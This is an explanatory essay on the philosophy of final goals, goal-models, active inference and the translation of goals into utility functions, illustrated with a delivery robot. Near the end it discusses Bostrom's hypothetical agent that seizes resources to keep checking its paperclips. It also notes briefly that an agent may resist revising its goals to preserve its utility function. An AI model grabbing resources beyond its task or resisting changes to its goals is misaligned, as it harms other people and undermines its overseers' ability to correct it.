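The philosopher Bernard Williams held that a chain of reasons must contain at least one reason that nothing else supports. Schmidtz thinks this treats a starting point as a foundation, which must stay in place to hold up the building. A starting point can also be like a launching pad, which a rocket leaves behind. He adds that once every choice in the chain has a justification, justifying the chain as a whole would add nothing.

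The second point may not succeed. Suppose Ann expects to pay her debt with £100 that Ben owes her, Ben expects to pay his with £100 from Cara, and Cara expects to pay hers with £100 from Ann. Each can name someone who will pay them, but none of them has any money. Similarly, if a means gets its point from its end, and every member of Kate's circle gets its point from another member, one can ask how any of them came to have a point.

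The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* describes a related problem called bootstrapping. If adopting an end were enough to give a person a reason to take the means to it, she could create reasons for herself just by adopting ends she had no reason to adopt. Suppose Kate lives for a feud with her neighbour. The feud motivates her each day, and staying alive lets her continue it, so it fits the circle as well as surgery does. The circle gives Schmidtz no grounds for objecting that the feud is petty, though he could object that it gives her less to live for than she might have had.

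He partly concedes this. He claims to show that choosing a final end can be rational, and leaves open whether there is anything to say about the rationality of the ends themselves. On that reading, the account does justify some choices, because a teenager who wants a career and picks one is serving a goal she already has. No choice has to support itself either, because the steps happen at different times. At seventeen Kate chose surgery because of the goals she had then, and at forty she has a reason to stay alive because of surgery. Her later reasons build on earlier ones instead of forming a circle, and they start from an instinct for which she had no reason.

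Whether that is enough depends on a wider dispute about reasons. Internalists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, hold that a person has a reason to do something only if it would serve something she is already motivated to pursue. Kate's choice meets that condition, so an internalist can accept that the account justifies it. Externalists hold that reasons come from whatever makes an action worth choosing. They would look for a reason in the patients whom surgery cures, and the circle does not include patients. For them, the account explains how Kate came to have her goal but does not justify it. Even an internalist cannot use the account to justify a goal for a person who no longer wants to live or cares about anything else. Schmidtz admits that his argument cannot start with such a person unless some other desire can take the place of the desire to survive.

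### Choosing between possible goals

Any career would have satisfied Kate's wish to settle on one, so that wish gives her no reason to prefer surgery to jazz guitar. The goal of finding something to live for is more helpful, because she can achieve it to a greater or lesser degree. Schmidtz suggests she consider whether she would be good at what she chooses. Kate enjoys the guitar, but her friends describe her playing as intolerable, so it will never give her the satisfaction of doing something well. She should also consider whether the goal is hard enough, since nobody would build model ships if they took only a moment to assemble, and how pursuing it would change her. A drug habit would leave her less able to pursue goals and less inclined to care about them. Even a chess champion who is entirely satisfied with his life may have lost the capacity to find anything else important.

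These considerations often fail to settle the matter. Schmidtz thinks that Kate should then pick something and hope to grow into it, as someone who needs a car should eventually buy one even if no model is clearly the best. Her choice will later give her standards that she lacked when she made it. After ten years as a surgeon, she will have a much more definite idea of who she is and what she wants, so she can tell whether a new project suits her. A utility function that ranked all her options would have to contain those standards at the start, but on Schmidtz's account she has yet to develop most of them.

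### Reasoning about final ends by specifying them

In Schmidtz's account, Kate reasons about what choosing surgery would do for her. She could also reason about the content of a final end. In *Specifying ends*, the philosopher Henry Richardson (1994) defends one way to do this, which he calls specification. A person replaces a vague end with a more definite version of it. Richardson distinguishes this from finding a means to an end and from deducing what to do from a rule.

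Suppose someone wants to be a good friend for its own sake, and a friend of hers is about to put his savings into a restaurant that is bound to fail. She decides that being a good friend includes telling him so. Telling him is part of being a good friend, as she now understands it, rather than a means to becoming one later. She could not have deduced this from the words "good friend", since another person might take them to require loyal support. She has made her end more definite, and this will change how she acts from now on.

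She could have specified it in many ways, so Richardson needs to explain why her choice was not arbitrary. In his dissertation *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), he argues that a person should specify each end in the way that best fits all her others. If the friend also cares about kindness, she will tell him in private, before he signs the lease. Richardson takes this idea from Aristotle's account of practical wisdom, in which trained perception helps a person notice which of her ends are at stake in a situation. He then extends it to ultimate ends, which people value solely for their own sake.

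*Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, Eugene Garver's review of the book that grew out of this work, gives two examples of how ends change. A person who wants his country to be secure, which hardly depends on him, may narrow that end to acting courageously, which he can achieve himself. Or he may set out to become a doctor, learn what becoming and being a doctor involve, and drop that end as law school looks better and better.

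The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick would have asked how anyone could weigh ends against each other without a common measure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning*, he assumed that a conflict between two considerations can be resolved rationally only by a third principle that is more general and more certain than either. Richardson denies that more general principles must have more authority. A mother may be surer that she must not miss her daughter's wedding than she is of any theory about work and family, and if the theory implies otherwise, she can reasonably revise it.

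An agent that revised its ends only to make them fit together better might never stop revising them. *Practical Reasoning Through Coherent Goal Specification* (2001) warns that a small change in circumstances can radically alter which set of goals is most coherent, so this kind of account needs some source of stability over time. Bratman's habits of not reconsidering plans could provide it. Richardson sets no fixed end point for deliberation and lets the person deliberating decide when to stop. Garver observes that this may be unwelcome, because an end that a person supports with reasons today is open to better reasons tomorrow. Some people may think it safer to hold their ends without reasons, and an agent that wanted to preserve its utility function would have the same motive.

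### Genes and goals

Schmidtz and Richardson both keep the category of final ends, but the AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks the distinction between terminal and instrumental goals is itself confused. He compares it to dividing genes into instrumental ones, which help an organism reproduce, and terminal ones, which the organism exists to pass on. Genes so crucial that evolution seldom modifies them, such as those for chlorophyll in plants, would be the natural candidates for terminal genes. The theory would even make good predictions, since other genes do tend to evolve in ways that help pass these on.

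But no genes are terminal in this sense. Some genes evolved first, and later ones had to be compatible with them. Ngo says evolution would be "fine" with replacing the early genes, but it can hardly do so without breaking everything that now depends on them.

Ngo thinks that human values grow in much the same way. A child starts with a few early values and develops strategies for achieving them. Those strategies become goals, which lead to further strategies. We can describe the resulting goals by which have power over others and which would be easiest to replace, without calling any of them terminal. For example, a boy might tell jokes to win his classmates' approval, then want to be funny, then take up writing comedy. By forty, his job, marriage and friendships may all have grown out of wanting to be funny, so giving up that goal would disrupt the rest of his life far more than giving up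 a particular show.

Bostrom's picture suggests that an agent first accumulates power and then uses it to pursue whatever it values. On Ngo's account, the agent is also building its values while it accumulates power. He suggests that conflicting goals should trade with each other and develop compromise goals that keep the most important parts of each.

### Employees, value drift and spinach

One person who replied to Ngo preferred to compare the mind to a company. The founders, who stand for the original goals, hire employees, who stand for subgoals, and those employees hire others until there are six layers of management. A subgoal that stops helping is usually dropped, but some persist, just as some employees are hard to dismiss, and these may come to override the original goals. Original goals can also fade or be displaced. For example, someone under pressure to lie at work might reason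 that honesty was only ever a means to an end, and overrule her conscience, which had made honesty one of her highest goals since childhood.

This keeps Ngo's observation that subgoals can become ends in themselves, but treats the change as a failure of management. The same person then asked why anyone should welcome it. Suppose a small research charity grows into a huge corporation and acquires the goals of making profits, beating its rivals and paying large bonuses. If its founders could press a button that prevented these new goals from forming and kept the resources for the original purpose, with no downside, surely they should press it. A sufficiently capable agent would in effect have such a button, so the fixed-goal picture might describe how agents end up even if it does not describe people now.

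Ngo answered a similar challenge by saying that an agent cannot create a goal without making it terminal to some degree, just as a company cannot hire people without giving them some influence over its culture. His critic pointed out that an agent can often compute what to do directly from the goal it already has, and asked why it could not do the same for larger plans. The delivery robot example supports the critic's point, since the robot works out the value of the key from the value of the delivery and never has to care about keys for their own sake. Ngo's premise is more plausible for minds that learn by forming habits and attachments, but he did not show that it holds for every mind.

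The button also suits the charity's founders better than it suits Kate. The founders had a definite purpose, which the corporation betrayed. Kate at seventeen wanted to acquire goals she did not have yet, so her later love of surgery is what she was hoping for. If she had pressed a button that stopped any new final goal from forming, she would have defeated the goal she was trying to protect.

Another reply defended the old distinction between instrumental and final goals by arguing that instrumental goals depend on beliefs about what they achieve. A man who eats spinach because he thinks it healthy may stop if he learns that it isn't, but if he likes the taste, he needs no such belief. He may also want to eat chocolate for its own sake while having an instrumental reason not to. An instrumental goal can also rest on a mistake in a way that a final goal cannot. Ngo's scale of replaceability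 leaves out this difference. The comedian's wish to be funny may be hard to replace because he loves being funny or because he needs the income to pay his mortgage, and only in the second case would a lottery win change his mind.

### What happens when the original reason goes

The best way to decide between these views is to remove the original reason for a goal and see whether the goal persists. If every new goal is a means to maximising a fixed utility function, the agent will drop the goal when it learns that the goal no longer helps. If Schmidtz is right, some goals will survive because the agent has come to pursue them for their own sake. Ngo's account suggests that a goal will last longer the more other goals have developed around it.

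The test works only if the agent knows that the original reason has gone and has had time to adjust. The robot that keeps fetching keys after the locks have gone may only be slow to learn. A new reason may also have replaced the old one, as when a surgeon who no longer cares about prestige still needs the salary.

People also persist with things they have stopped caring about. Amit (2018), in *Rational Desire and Organic Holism of Justification*, gives the examples of old hobbies and of friendships that have become lifeless routines. He distinguishes ends that a person values, which give her a justification for acting, from ends that merely move her, like a smoker's desire for cigarettes he doesn't even enjoy. Such a routine might technically count as a final goal, but it is very different from Kate's devotion to surgery. One can tell them apart by what the person does when the goal becomes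 hard to pursue, and by what she refuses to do. Someone who plays chess on Thursdays out of habit will probably stop if the club closes, whereas someone who loves chess will find another club. A surgeon who cares about surgery for its own sake will not botch an operation to finish early, even if nobody would find out.

People seem to keep some goals they adopted as means after those goals stop serving their original purpose, but not others. Many people never grow to love their jobs, as another of Ngo's critics observed, and would leave if the pay stopped. But people go on loving a husband or wife who has died, even though this no longer gives them anyone to live with and makes it harder to find someone else. A defender of the fixed-utility view could say that they valued that particular person all along and only learned whom they valued when they met. This is strained in Kate's case, because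 before she met him, she could have come to love many other men in the same way.

The human cases do not show that an artificial agent would change in this way. A planner that recalculates the value of every subgoal cannot come to value one for its own sake, but an agent that learns values from experience might. Whether language-model agents drift from their assigned goals is a question for experiment. Engineers can also control the test better on a machine than anyone can on Kate. They can tell the delivery robot that deliveries have stopped for good, give it time to revise its estimates, and check that keys no longer serve any of its other purposes. If it still uses its battery to collect them, and looks for another way to the front desk when somebody blocks the corridor, collecting keys has become one of its final goals.

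## The view that agents steer towards a picture of what they want

The delivery robot's goal, "get the key", is simple to state, and the robot can tell at once whether it has succeeded. An architect who wants to build a great cathedral has an idea of how the nave, windows and tower should fit together that no short description captures. Richard Ngo wants to understand the goals of intelligent agents in general as being like the architect's. His *On Goal-Models* (2026) defines a goal-model as a representation of how an agent wants the world to be, of the same kind as its model of how the world is. The robot already has a map showing where the parcel is now. Its goal-model would be a second map showing the parcel on the desk in the third-floor office, and the robot would act to make the first map match the second.

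### Deep but local

A utility function has to score every possible state or history of the world, so it usually has to rely on fairly simple features, such as how much of each good people consume or how well off they are. Ngo therefore calls utility functions "global but shallow" and goal-models "local but deep". The architect's goal-model contains a lot about one cathedral and almost nothing about a world in which a flood has destroyed her city. She might be unable to choose between a 60 per cent chance of one design and a 40 per cent chance of another. Ngo thinks this is the wrong question to ask her, because refusing to compromise on their vision is part of what makes architects great.

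He also thinks it is an advantage that we can speak of the distance between a belief and a goal, and of moving towards a goal. Yet he says it may be very hard to score how far a cathedral is from the ideal. These claims are consistent only if the architect can compare small changes without measuring the whole distance. For example, she may be sure that taller windows would improve the design but have no idea how close it is to what she wants.

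The proposal borrows from predictive processing, a family of theories on which beliefs and goals are both models that generate predictions. Beliefs mainly predict what the agent will observe, and goals mainly "predict" what it will do. Ngo finds this incomplete, much as describing a parliament as a device that produces laws with certain probabilities would leave out the interesting part, which is how its members disagree, bargain and settle on a law. He suspects that a world-model similarly consists of many partial models that have to reach some consensus, but he doesn't know how they do it. He calls his own idea "fairly inchoate" because he defines a goal-model by comparison with a world-model and admits that he doesn't know what a world-model is.

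One reader of the post suggested that the extra depth could help someone repair a confused goal. A utility function is like a table that lists an output for every input, while a goal-model is more like the program that computes them. Suppose the child who loved spaceships at eight learns that her idea of a spaceship was confused. A table that scores worlds by their spaceships wouldn't help her repair it. A goal-model might also include how spaceships were connected to other things she cared about, such as travelling far from home, and she could rebuild the goal from those connections.

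### Selection and control

A rocket locked on to a target keeps checking whether it is on course and corrects itself when it isn't. It does not calculate how bad it would be to miss by ten metres on the left or twenty on the right. Ngo connects this example with a distinction from Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019).

A selection process can try many options and get feedback on each, and only its final output matters. Demski's main example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that constructs a candidate solution, scores it and tries again. A control process gets only one path. A heat-seeking missile, for example, cannot test a path and then start again, and every turn it makes affects which turns it can make next. To find its target by selection, it would need something like the imaginary device in the forum post *Control vs Selection*, which can teleport its user to any point in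 space and back.

The delivery robot selects when it compares routes on its map, and it controls when it corrects its wheels to stay in the middle of the corridor. A chess program also does both, because it searches through many possible moves before making one in the real game, where every move counts. Demski thinks putting a search inside a controller is the best known way to make the controller powerful, but a controller can work without one. A plant, for example, achieves complicated things in a complicated environment, and no part of it seems to represent a target. Demski offers no formal definition, and he wonders whether selection and control are two kinds of process or two ways of analysing the same process.

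Ngo thinks that control describes an agent best when it is already close to its goal. A chief executive, for example, mostly tries to keep her company on a steady upward course. A school student who wants to run a major company is far from his goal, so he first has to select a plan based on how likely each one is to succeed. These examples could suggest, perhaps wrongly, that selection is the outer process, which picks the goals, and control is the inner one, which carries them out.

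Ngo suggests that another control process lies outside both. People have conceptions of themselves, such as "I'm a good person" or "I'm successful", and constantly adjust their lives to keep these true. They choose goals and plans that fit these conceptions and avoid evidence that conflicts with them. On this account, the student's picture of himself as a future success gives him the criteria for choosing a plan, so the outermost process is maintaining an identity.

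This theory covers how agents generate goals as well as what goals are. It would explain why Kate, after ten years as a surgeon, can tell whether a new project suits her. It also makes sense of self-deception, which is puzzling in an ideal maximiser that cares only about outcomes in the world, because such an agent seldom has a reason to avoid information it could get without giving anything up. But Ngo supports the claim only with examples, and he leaves open where identities come from. One answer in the discussion was that people adopt identities that fit their previous ones, and that the first came from whatever the brain's reward system reinforced. Someone with a strong enough identity may then keep it even under torture. If this is right, control is the outermost process in an adult, but it developed after reinforcement.

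Another reader objected that the student is controlling throughout, because he will have only one career and cannot try several before choosing. The objection seems correct on Demski's definitions. It does little to weaken Ngo's account of identity, but it means that the distance to a goal does not determine whether an agent is selecting or controlling, since the student selects among imagined careers and controls his actual one.

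### Goals as probability distributions

Active inference, a theory of perception and action from neuroscience, comes closest to a formal version of this view. Levine describes a goal as "a prediction the agent works to make true". The agent has a goal distribution, which assigns a probability to every observation it might make, with high probabilities for the observations it would like to have. For example, a creature whose goal distribution is concentrated on a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising, so it puts on a coat.

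The agent scores each policy π, meaning each rule for choosing its actions, by its expected free energy, and picks a policy with a low score:

F(π) = Σₜ E[−log g(xₜ)] − Σₜ I(zₜ; xₜ)

Here xₜ is the observation at time t and zₜ is the state of the world, which the agent may not be able to see directly. The first sum is the expected surprise of the observations under the goal distribution. In the second sum, I(zₜ; xₜ) is how much information the agent expects the observation to give it about the state.

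If we define the utility of a series of observations as u = Σₜ log g(xₜ), the first sum is minus the expected utility, so an agent that minimised it alone would maximise expected utility. The information term adds a reward for learning. The two approaches therefore agree whenever that term is zero or is the same for every policy.

Suppose that the robot is about to make the last move of its shift. It can go to the charging point, or it can look into a room that is equally likely to be tidy or untidy. Its goal distribution gives 0.4 to seeing the charging point, 0.3 to seeing a tidy room and 0.3 to seeing an untidy one. With natural logarithms, the scores are:

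- Charging point: −log 0.4 − 0 = 0.92
- Room: −log 0.3 − log 2 = 1.20 − 0.69 = 0.51

The robot chooses the action with the lower score, so it looks into the room, although it will never use what it learns. A maximiser with utility log g would go and charge instead.

In some worlds no action is more informative than another. Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, discusses a standard case in which the state changes linearly, all noise follows a bell curve and the agent's actions add to the state. If the sensor is equally accurate everywhere, the information term is constant and only goal-seeking affects the agent's choice. Corva shows that the term matters again when accuracy depends on where the agent is, as it does for a person who walks closer to a sign to read it. In the smallest example, an agent that stays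 put expects 0.55 units of information from its next observation, while one that moves to a place where the sensor is noisier expects 0.17.

Other versions of the theory also favour actions that teach the agent how its world works. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025) does this with a term called novelty.

Some supporters of active inference go further and claim that expected utility theory is a special case of it. Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, disputes the examples they use. In one, an agent stands in a T-shaped maze with a reward in one arm and an equal penalty in the other. It can enter an arm at once, with no way back, or use its first move to read a cue that reveals where the reward is. Supporters said that a utility maximiser would ignore the cue. Kuhn points out that guessing is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0 and reading the cue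 first is worth 1, so a maximiser that plans both moves reads the cue. Levine agrees that such an agent values information as a means. He regards the information term as a substitute for that planning that takes less computation, since it values information directly, one step ahead. The substitute can lead an agent to seek information it cannot use, as the robot did when it inspected the room on its last move.

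When an agent can see the whole state of the world, the information term becomes the unpredictability of what it will see, and the score measures how far the predicted outcomes are from the goal distribution. Taken literally, this score can favour a policy that sometimes fails over one that always succeeds. If the robot's goal distribution gives 0.8 to a successful delivery and 0.2 to a failed one, a policy that always succeeds scores 0.22, while a policy that succeeds 80 per cent of the time scores a perfect 0. A designer can reduce the problem by giving success a probability close to 1, but the example shows that matching a goal distribution is different from pursuing the highest-ranked outcome.

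Active inference formalises the idea of steering towards a prediction, but it loses much of what Ngo wanted. A goal distribution assigns a number to every possible observation, so it is as global as a utility function, and any bounded utility function over observations can be rewritten as a goal distribution. Active inference also leaves out how the partial models inside an agent come to agree, the part Ngo found interesting.

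### Predicting what a successful agent would do

An agent can also act on a picture of success by imagining that it has succeeded and working out what it must have done. The decision transformer, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a neural network that works this way. It learns from records of what agents saw, did and achieved. Its user specifies a high score, and the network predicts the next action of an agent that went on to get that score. A reader of Ngo's post recommended it as a toy model of goal-models because it has no utility function and may be unable to report how likely it is to reach its goal, yet performs decently with little computation.

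Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, study agents that choose each action with its probability given success. By Bayes' rule, this is:

P(a | success) = P(success | a) · P(a) / P(success)

Suppose the robot learns from records of 1,000 earlier robots that found the office locked. Of these, 900 waited at the door (action a), and 20 per cent of them completed the delivery. The other 100 fetched the key (action b), and 90 per cent of them succeeded. Waiting therefore produced 180 successes and fetching the key produced 90. Two thirds of the successful robots waited, so a robot that imitates them will wait two times in three, although fetching the key is far better. The imitating robot will succeed 43 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for the robots it learned from and 90 per cent for a robot that always fetches the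 key.

The prediction is accurate. Most successful robots did wait, because waiting was so common. The error is to assume that what successful agents did is what would make the robot succeed. More records of the same kind would not correct this, but practice would. If the robot acts on its predictions and learns only from its own successes, the share of the time it waits falls from 67 per cent to 31, 9 and 2 per cent over three rounds. Douglas and colleagues prove that this procedure converges on an optimal policy, provided the agent starts with some chance of taking every action.

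Douglas and colleagues also show that such an agent can underestimate how well it will play later. In their card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, and anything else loses. Among players who choose at random, a heart start wins twice as often as a diamond start, so an agent that predicts successful players begins with a heart two times in three. If it began with a diamond, it would play the other two and win. It usually misses this better opening because its predictions treat its later moves as random, like those of the players it learned from. Retraining also helped in practice. A small network was trained on every possible game of noughts and crosses and told to predict a win. Moving first against a random opponent, it averaged 0.71 points a game, and 0.83 after two rounds of training on its own games.

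Another fault appears when the original agents had information that the predictor lacks. Suppose human couriers can hear whether anyone is in the office and wait only when somebody is, so every courier who waits gets in. A deaf robot trained on their records will sometimes wait outside an empty office and treat its own waiting as evidence that somebody is there.

Luck causes a further problem, which Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) demonstrate with a gambling game in *You Can't Count on Luck*. One action always pays 1, while another sometimes pays 1 but loses 2.5 on average. An agent that copies what players did when they received 1 learns from the winning gambles and none of the losing ones, so it gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17. Unlimited data would not change this. Paster and colleagues propose grouping similar stretches of behaviour and aiming for a high average result across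 a group, which removes the influence of luck. With that change, their agent chose the safe action and earned 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a general proof that learning from desired returns finds the best policy only under stricter conditions than standard methods need, including a world with almost no randomness.

These are faults in one way of using a picture of success, and a goal-model could work differently. But they show that an agent with a detailed picture of its goal still needs to know what its own actions cause. The robot with two maps also needs a way to tell which action will make the first map more like the second.

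### Settling for enough

An agent that has a target instead of a ranking can stop when it gets close enough. The economist Herbert Simon called this "satisficing", and *Rationality within Reason* (Schmidtz, 1992) explains when it makes sense. A satisficer in a cafeteria takes the first meal that is tasty and nutritious enough. An optimiser walks to the end of the line, or stops once looking further is no longer worth the effort. If she thinks she has a 30 per cent chance of finding a meal better by 2 units, and the effort of walking on would lose her 1 unit, she stops because the expected gain is only 0.6 units. The satisficer may stop at the same meal because it is good enough, and he doesn't need to estimate what lies further along.

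Schmidtz thinks that satisficing is rational when a narrow goal competes with the rest of a person's life. Someone buying toothpaste cares so little about the difference between a satisfactory brand and the best one that even working out when to stop looking would waste her time. He also suspects that people have more reason to satisfice when their goals are concrete. An acquaintance of his listed the features he wanted in a house and resolved to buy the first one that had 85 per cent of them. The first house he saw qualified, so he bought it and stayed. The example fits a goal-model well, because an agent with a detailed picture of what it wants can recognise a match without surveying the alternatives.

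Satisficing stops being rational when a better option is already available. If a seller receives offers of $200,000 and $210,000 at the same time, both may be satisfactory, but that gives her no reason to take the lower one. Schmidtz therefore treats satisficing as a strategy that serves a person's wider aim of making her life go as well as possible. An agent with only a threshold would have no reason to prefer the higher offer, so it needs at least some ranking of options above "good enough". Ngo's uncompromising architect has a different problem, since she may reject every cathedral she could build.

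### Clean and messy goals

In Ngo's examples, an agent has one clear picture at a time of what it wants, whereas Quintin Pope described a spread of values in his reply to nostalgebraist. Shard theory, which Pope and Alex Turner developed, explains how people acquire such values. According to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a person's reward system responds to a friend smiling at her joke by strengthening the thoughts that led to it. Over time this produces a "shard", an influence on her decisions that becomes active in similar situations. Her values consist of many such shards.

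Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* contrasts two ways an agent could be built. In "clean" goal-directedness, the goal is stored separately from the beliefs and skills that serve it, so an engineer could turn the delivery robot into a window cleaner by changing only the goal. The fixed-goal agent is an extreme case of this. In "messy" goal-directedness, the agent's direction comes from a tangle of habits, impulses and desires that different situations set off, and it is hard to say which parts are goals, beliefs or abilities. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who doesn't want a cookie until he walks past the jar and finds himself reaching for one.

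Carlsmith illustrates how values can affect abilities with two applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants to give his wages to animal charities, while Fred enjoys the work. Even if they are equally intelligent and strong, Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion will distract him and make him hesitate. In a clean agent, by contrast, changing the goal would not affect the abilities.

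He sees the contrast as a spectrum, though he admits that it isn't fully clear to him, and puts people somewhere in the middle. They can plan for almost any task described to them, but they also do much of their work by feel. Varied environments favour explicit planning, while familiar ones that demand speed favour habits. A bond trader with good instincts may outperform a colleague who reasons through every trade, but lose that advantage when both move to an unfamiliar market such as cryptocurrency. An agent that mixes planning and habit can still seek power, as people do.

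Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses a similar idea to predict the behaviour of AI systems. In its model, motivations "vote" for actions, and one motivation may be as small as wanting a closing bracket after an opening one. An agent can have many such motivations without having a coherent long-term goal. Bose (2024), in *Shard Theory*, objects that shard theory neglects top-down influences, which may make human values less dependent on the situation. Ngo's identities would be an influence of this kind. For example, a man who thinks of himself as honest may refuse to lie in a new situation, where he has had no chance to form a habit of honesty.

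### When the picture cannot come true

A defender of utility functions can reply that agents most need a ranking of outcomes when their goals conflict or fail. Suppose the money for the cathedral runs short, and the architect can afford the windows or the tower but not both. Her picture includes both, so any cathedral she can now build will depart from it, and she has to decide which departure is worse. The rocket example obscures this problem because the rocket has a single target, which someone else chose.

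Measuring how far each future is from the picture already ranks the futures. If the architect could say how far each reachable future was from her ideal, and could weight those distances by probability, she would have a utility function over those futures. Bargaining between partial models needs something similar, because it depends on how much the part of her that wants the tower would give up to keep it.

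The reply shows that an agent with goal-models must be able to compare some second-best outcomes, but not that it had those comparisons all along. The reader who likened a goal-model to a program thought one could sometimes derive a preference ordering from it, perhaps only partial or approximate, for the area in which the agent has to act. The architect might work out that she prefers the windows by recalling that she designed the whole building around the light, even if she had never considered the question before the money ran out.

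Schmidtz describes a man who must choose between fighting for a cause he believes in and staying with a family that needs him. Neither goal serves the other, and Schmidtz thinks there may be no best trade-off between them. The man could use a utility function to get an answer, but he would have to invent the numbers to put into it. He can still choose, and he may regard his choice as the best by one of his ideals and the worst by the other.

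## Whether pursuing goals can be rewritten as maximising utility

Numbers are easy to find when an agent has only one goal. Every outcome in which it achieves the goal gets a utility of 1, and every other outcome gets 0. The expected utility of a plan π for a goal G is then just the plan's probability of success:

EU(π) = P(G | π) · 1 + P(not G | π) · 0 = P(G | π)

If the delivery robot has a 0.9 probability of success when it fetches the key and 0.2 when it waits, these probabilities are also the expected utilities, so it fetches the key. On this translation, a goal is a very simple utility function, and the two descriptions seem to differ only in notation.

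### What the simplest translation leaves out

Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, cite their 1990 work showing that the translation works only for utility functions with two values, one for every success and one for every failure. With other utility functions, the plan most likely to succeed may not be the best. Suppose a delivery before noon is worth 10, one after noon is worth 6, and a failed delivery is worth 0. A plan with a 90 per cent chance of a late delivery has an expected utility of 5.4, while a plan with a 70 per cent chance of an early one has an expected utility of 7.

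Two utility values, one for success and one for failure, are too few for most errands. Someone who asks for three library books would rather have two than none. A parcel that arrives five minutes late is usually better than one that arrives tomorrow, and a robot that delivers it using half its battery does better than one that uses the whole battery. Some goals also apply throughout a period and not just at the end of the plan, such as keeping a room between 65 and 75 degrees from nine until five.

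Haddawy and Hanks therefore score the whole course of events, c, by adding up how far it satisfies each goal and how well it conserves resources. In its simplest form, their function is:

U(c) = Σᵢ kᵢ · Uᵢ(c) + k_R · U_R(c)

Here Uᵢ(c) measures how far the agent satisfies goal i, from 0 to 1. U_R(c) scores resources such as fuel on the same scale, and the weights k set how much each term matters. Suppose the robot's weights are 0.6 for an urgent parcel, 0.1 for a catalogue and 0.3 for its battery. Delivering both would drain the battery and score 0.7. Delivering only the parcel would leave the battery half full and score 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75, so the robot leaves the catalogue for later.

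Deadlines get weights too. In one of their examples, a farm can deliver up to 10 tons of tomatoes an hour to a warehouse. Each hourly delivery from 8 a.m. to noon has a weight of 1/10, and the weights then fall steadily from 12/156 at 1 p.m. to 1/156 at midnight. A full load therefore scores 0.1 at 10 a.m. and about 0.045 at 6 p.m. If half a load is worth half as much as a full one, half a load at 10 a.m. scores 0.05, slightly more than a full load at 6 p.m.

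The sum is valid only if the value of satisfying one goal does not depend on whether the others are satisfied. This condition fails for "have the truck fuelled and loaded by 7 a.m.", since a loaded truck with no fuel is useless. Haddawy and Hanks treat that as one goal with two interacting parts. But "have the truck at the depot" and "have the truck clean" can be separate goals even if the only road is muddy, because the mud makes it hard to achieve both but does not change the value of achieving either.

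Goals are still useful to a designer, even though a utility function can cover everything they cover, because a planner can work backwards from a goal. A planner that can only check which of two complete outcomes is better has to invent whole plans and compare them. In their delivery example, Haddawy and Hanks cut 41 possible plans to 13 without the exact utility function, using only the facts that less fuel, earlier deliveries and larger deliveries are better.

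### Many utility functions for one set of goals

The weights in that sum had to come from elsewhere, because the goals "deliver the parcel" and "save the battery" do not contain them. In *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, Wellman and Doyle (1991) explain what information a goal does contain. They count a condition as a goal if, all else being equal, the agent likes outcomes with it at least as much as outcomes without it. A hungry monkey may have the goal of getting bananas without preferring every outcome with bananas to every outcome without them, because it might slip on a peel on the way or miss out on something better.

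On this definition, a set of goals ranks one outcome above another only if the first satisfies every goal that the second does and nothing else differs. Suppose the robot's goals are to deliver a parcel and to end the day charged. Both of these utility functions fit:

| Outcome | Function A | Function B |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered and charged | 10 | 10 |
| Delivered but flat | 8 | 3 |
| Charged but not delivered | 3 | 8 |
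| Neither | 0 | 0 |

If the robot has time for only one of the two, it delivers under A and charges under B. The goals don't determine which it should do. Translating goals into utilities therefore requires adding information, and translating utilities into goals loses some.

What counts as a goal can also depend on how someone describes the outcomes. Wellman and Doyle's example is a person who likes wearing a raincoat in the rain and dislikes it otherwise. If the description treats the coat and the rain as separate facts, wearing a raincoat is not one of her goals, because her preference reverses when the rain stops. Staying dry is a better candidate. Their definition also casts doubt on the common planning step of splitting a joint goal into its parts. Someone moving house may want both the bed dismantled and the van at the door, but if the van isn't coming, she would rather have the bed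 in one piece.

Wellman and Doyle observe that, in planning, adopting a goal expresses both a view that it is desirable and a commitment to pursuing it. They deliberately analyse only the desirability, leaving out the commitment, which determines when an agent stops pursuing the goal.

### The hundredth part

Suppose an agent has the goal of making 100 parts and is 95 per cent sure that it has made them. If its rule is to drop the goal at 95 per cent, it stops. An agent that maximises the 0–1 utility has an expected utility of 0.95 if it stops. Suppose, though, that it can recount the parts at no cost, and that each recount has a four in five chance of revealing any shortfall, which the agent then makes up. One recount cuts the chance of failure from 0.05 to 0.01, so expected utility rises to 0.99. A second recount raises it to 0.998 and a third to 0.9996. The gains shrink but never reach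 zero, so the maximiser keeps counting.

*Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, makes the same argument about an agent that wants only ten paperclips. The agent would always rather become surer that there are ten than do nothing. Bostrom worries that it would turn most available resources into equipment for checking, which would harm everyone else.

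If checking uses up utility, the maximiser stops when another recount would use up more than it gains. At 0.005 units per recount, the first two are worthwhile, because they gain 0.04 and 0.008, but the third gains only 0.0016. If each recount uses up more than 0.04, the maximiser stops at 95 per cent, just like the agent with the threshold. The resource term in Haddawy and Hanks's function accounts for what checking uses up. The designer still has to make the term cover everything she cares about, since an agent penalised only for draining its own battery may drain somebody else's to keep checking.

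When checking is free, no utility function that looks only at whether the parts exist can reproduce the threshold. Let u₁ be the utility of having 100 parts and u₀ the utility of falling short. The agent made the parts because it preferred having them, so u₁ is greater than u₀. But it also turns down a free recount, and this is optimal only if

0.95u₁ + 0.05u₀ ≥ 0.99u₁ + 0.01u₀

which requires u₀ to be at least as great as u₁. The two requirements contradict each other.

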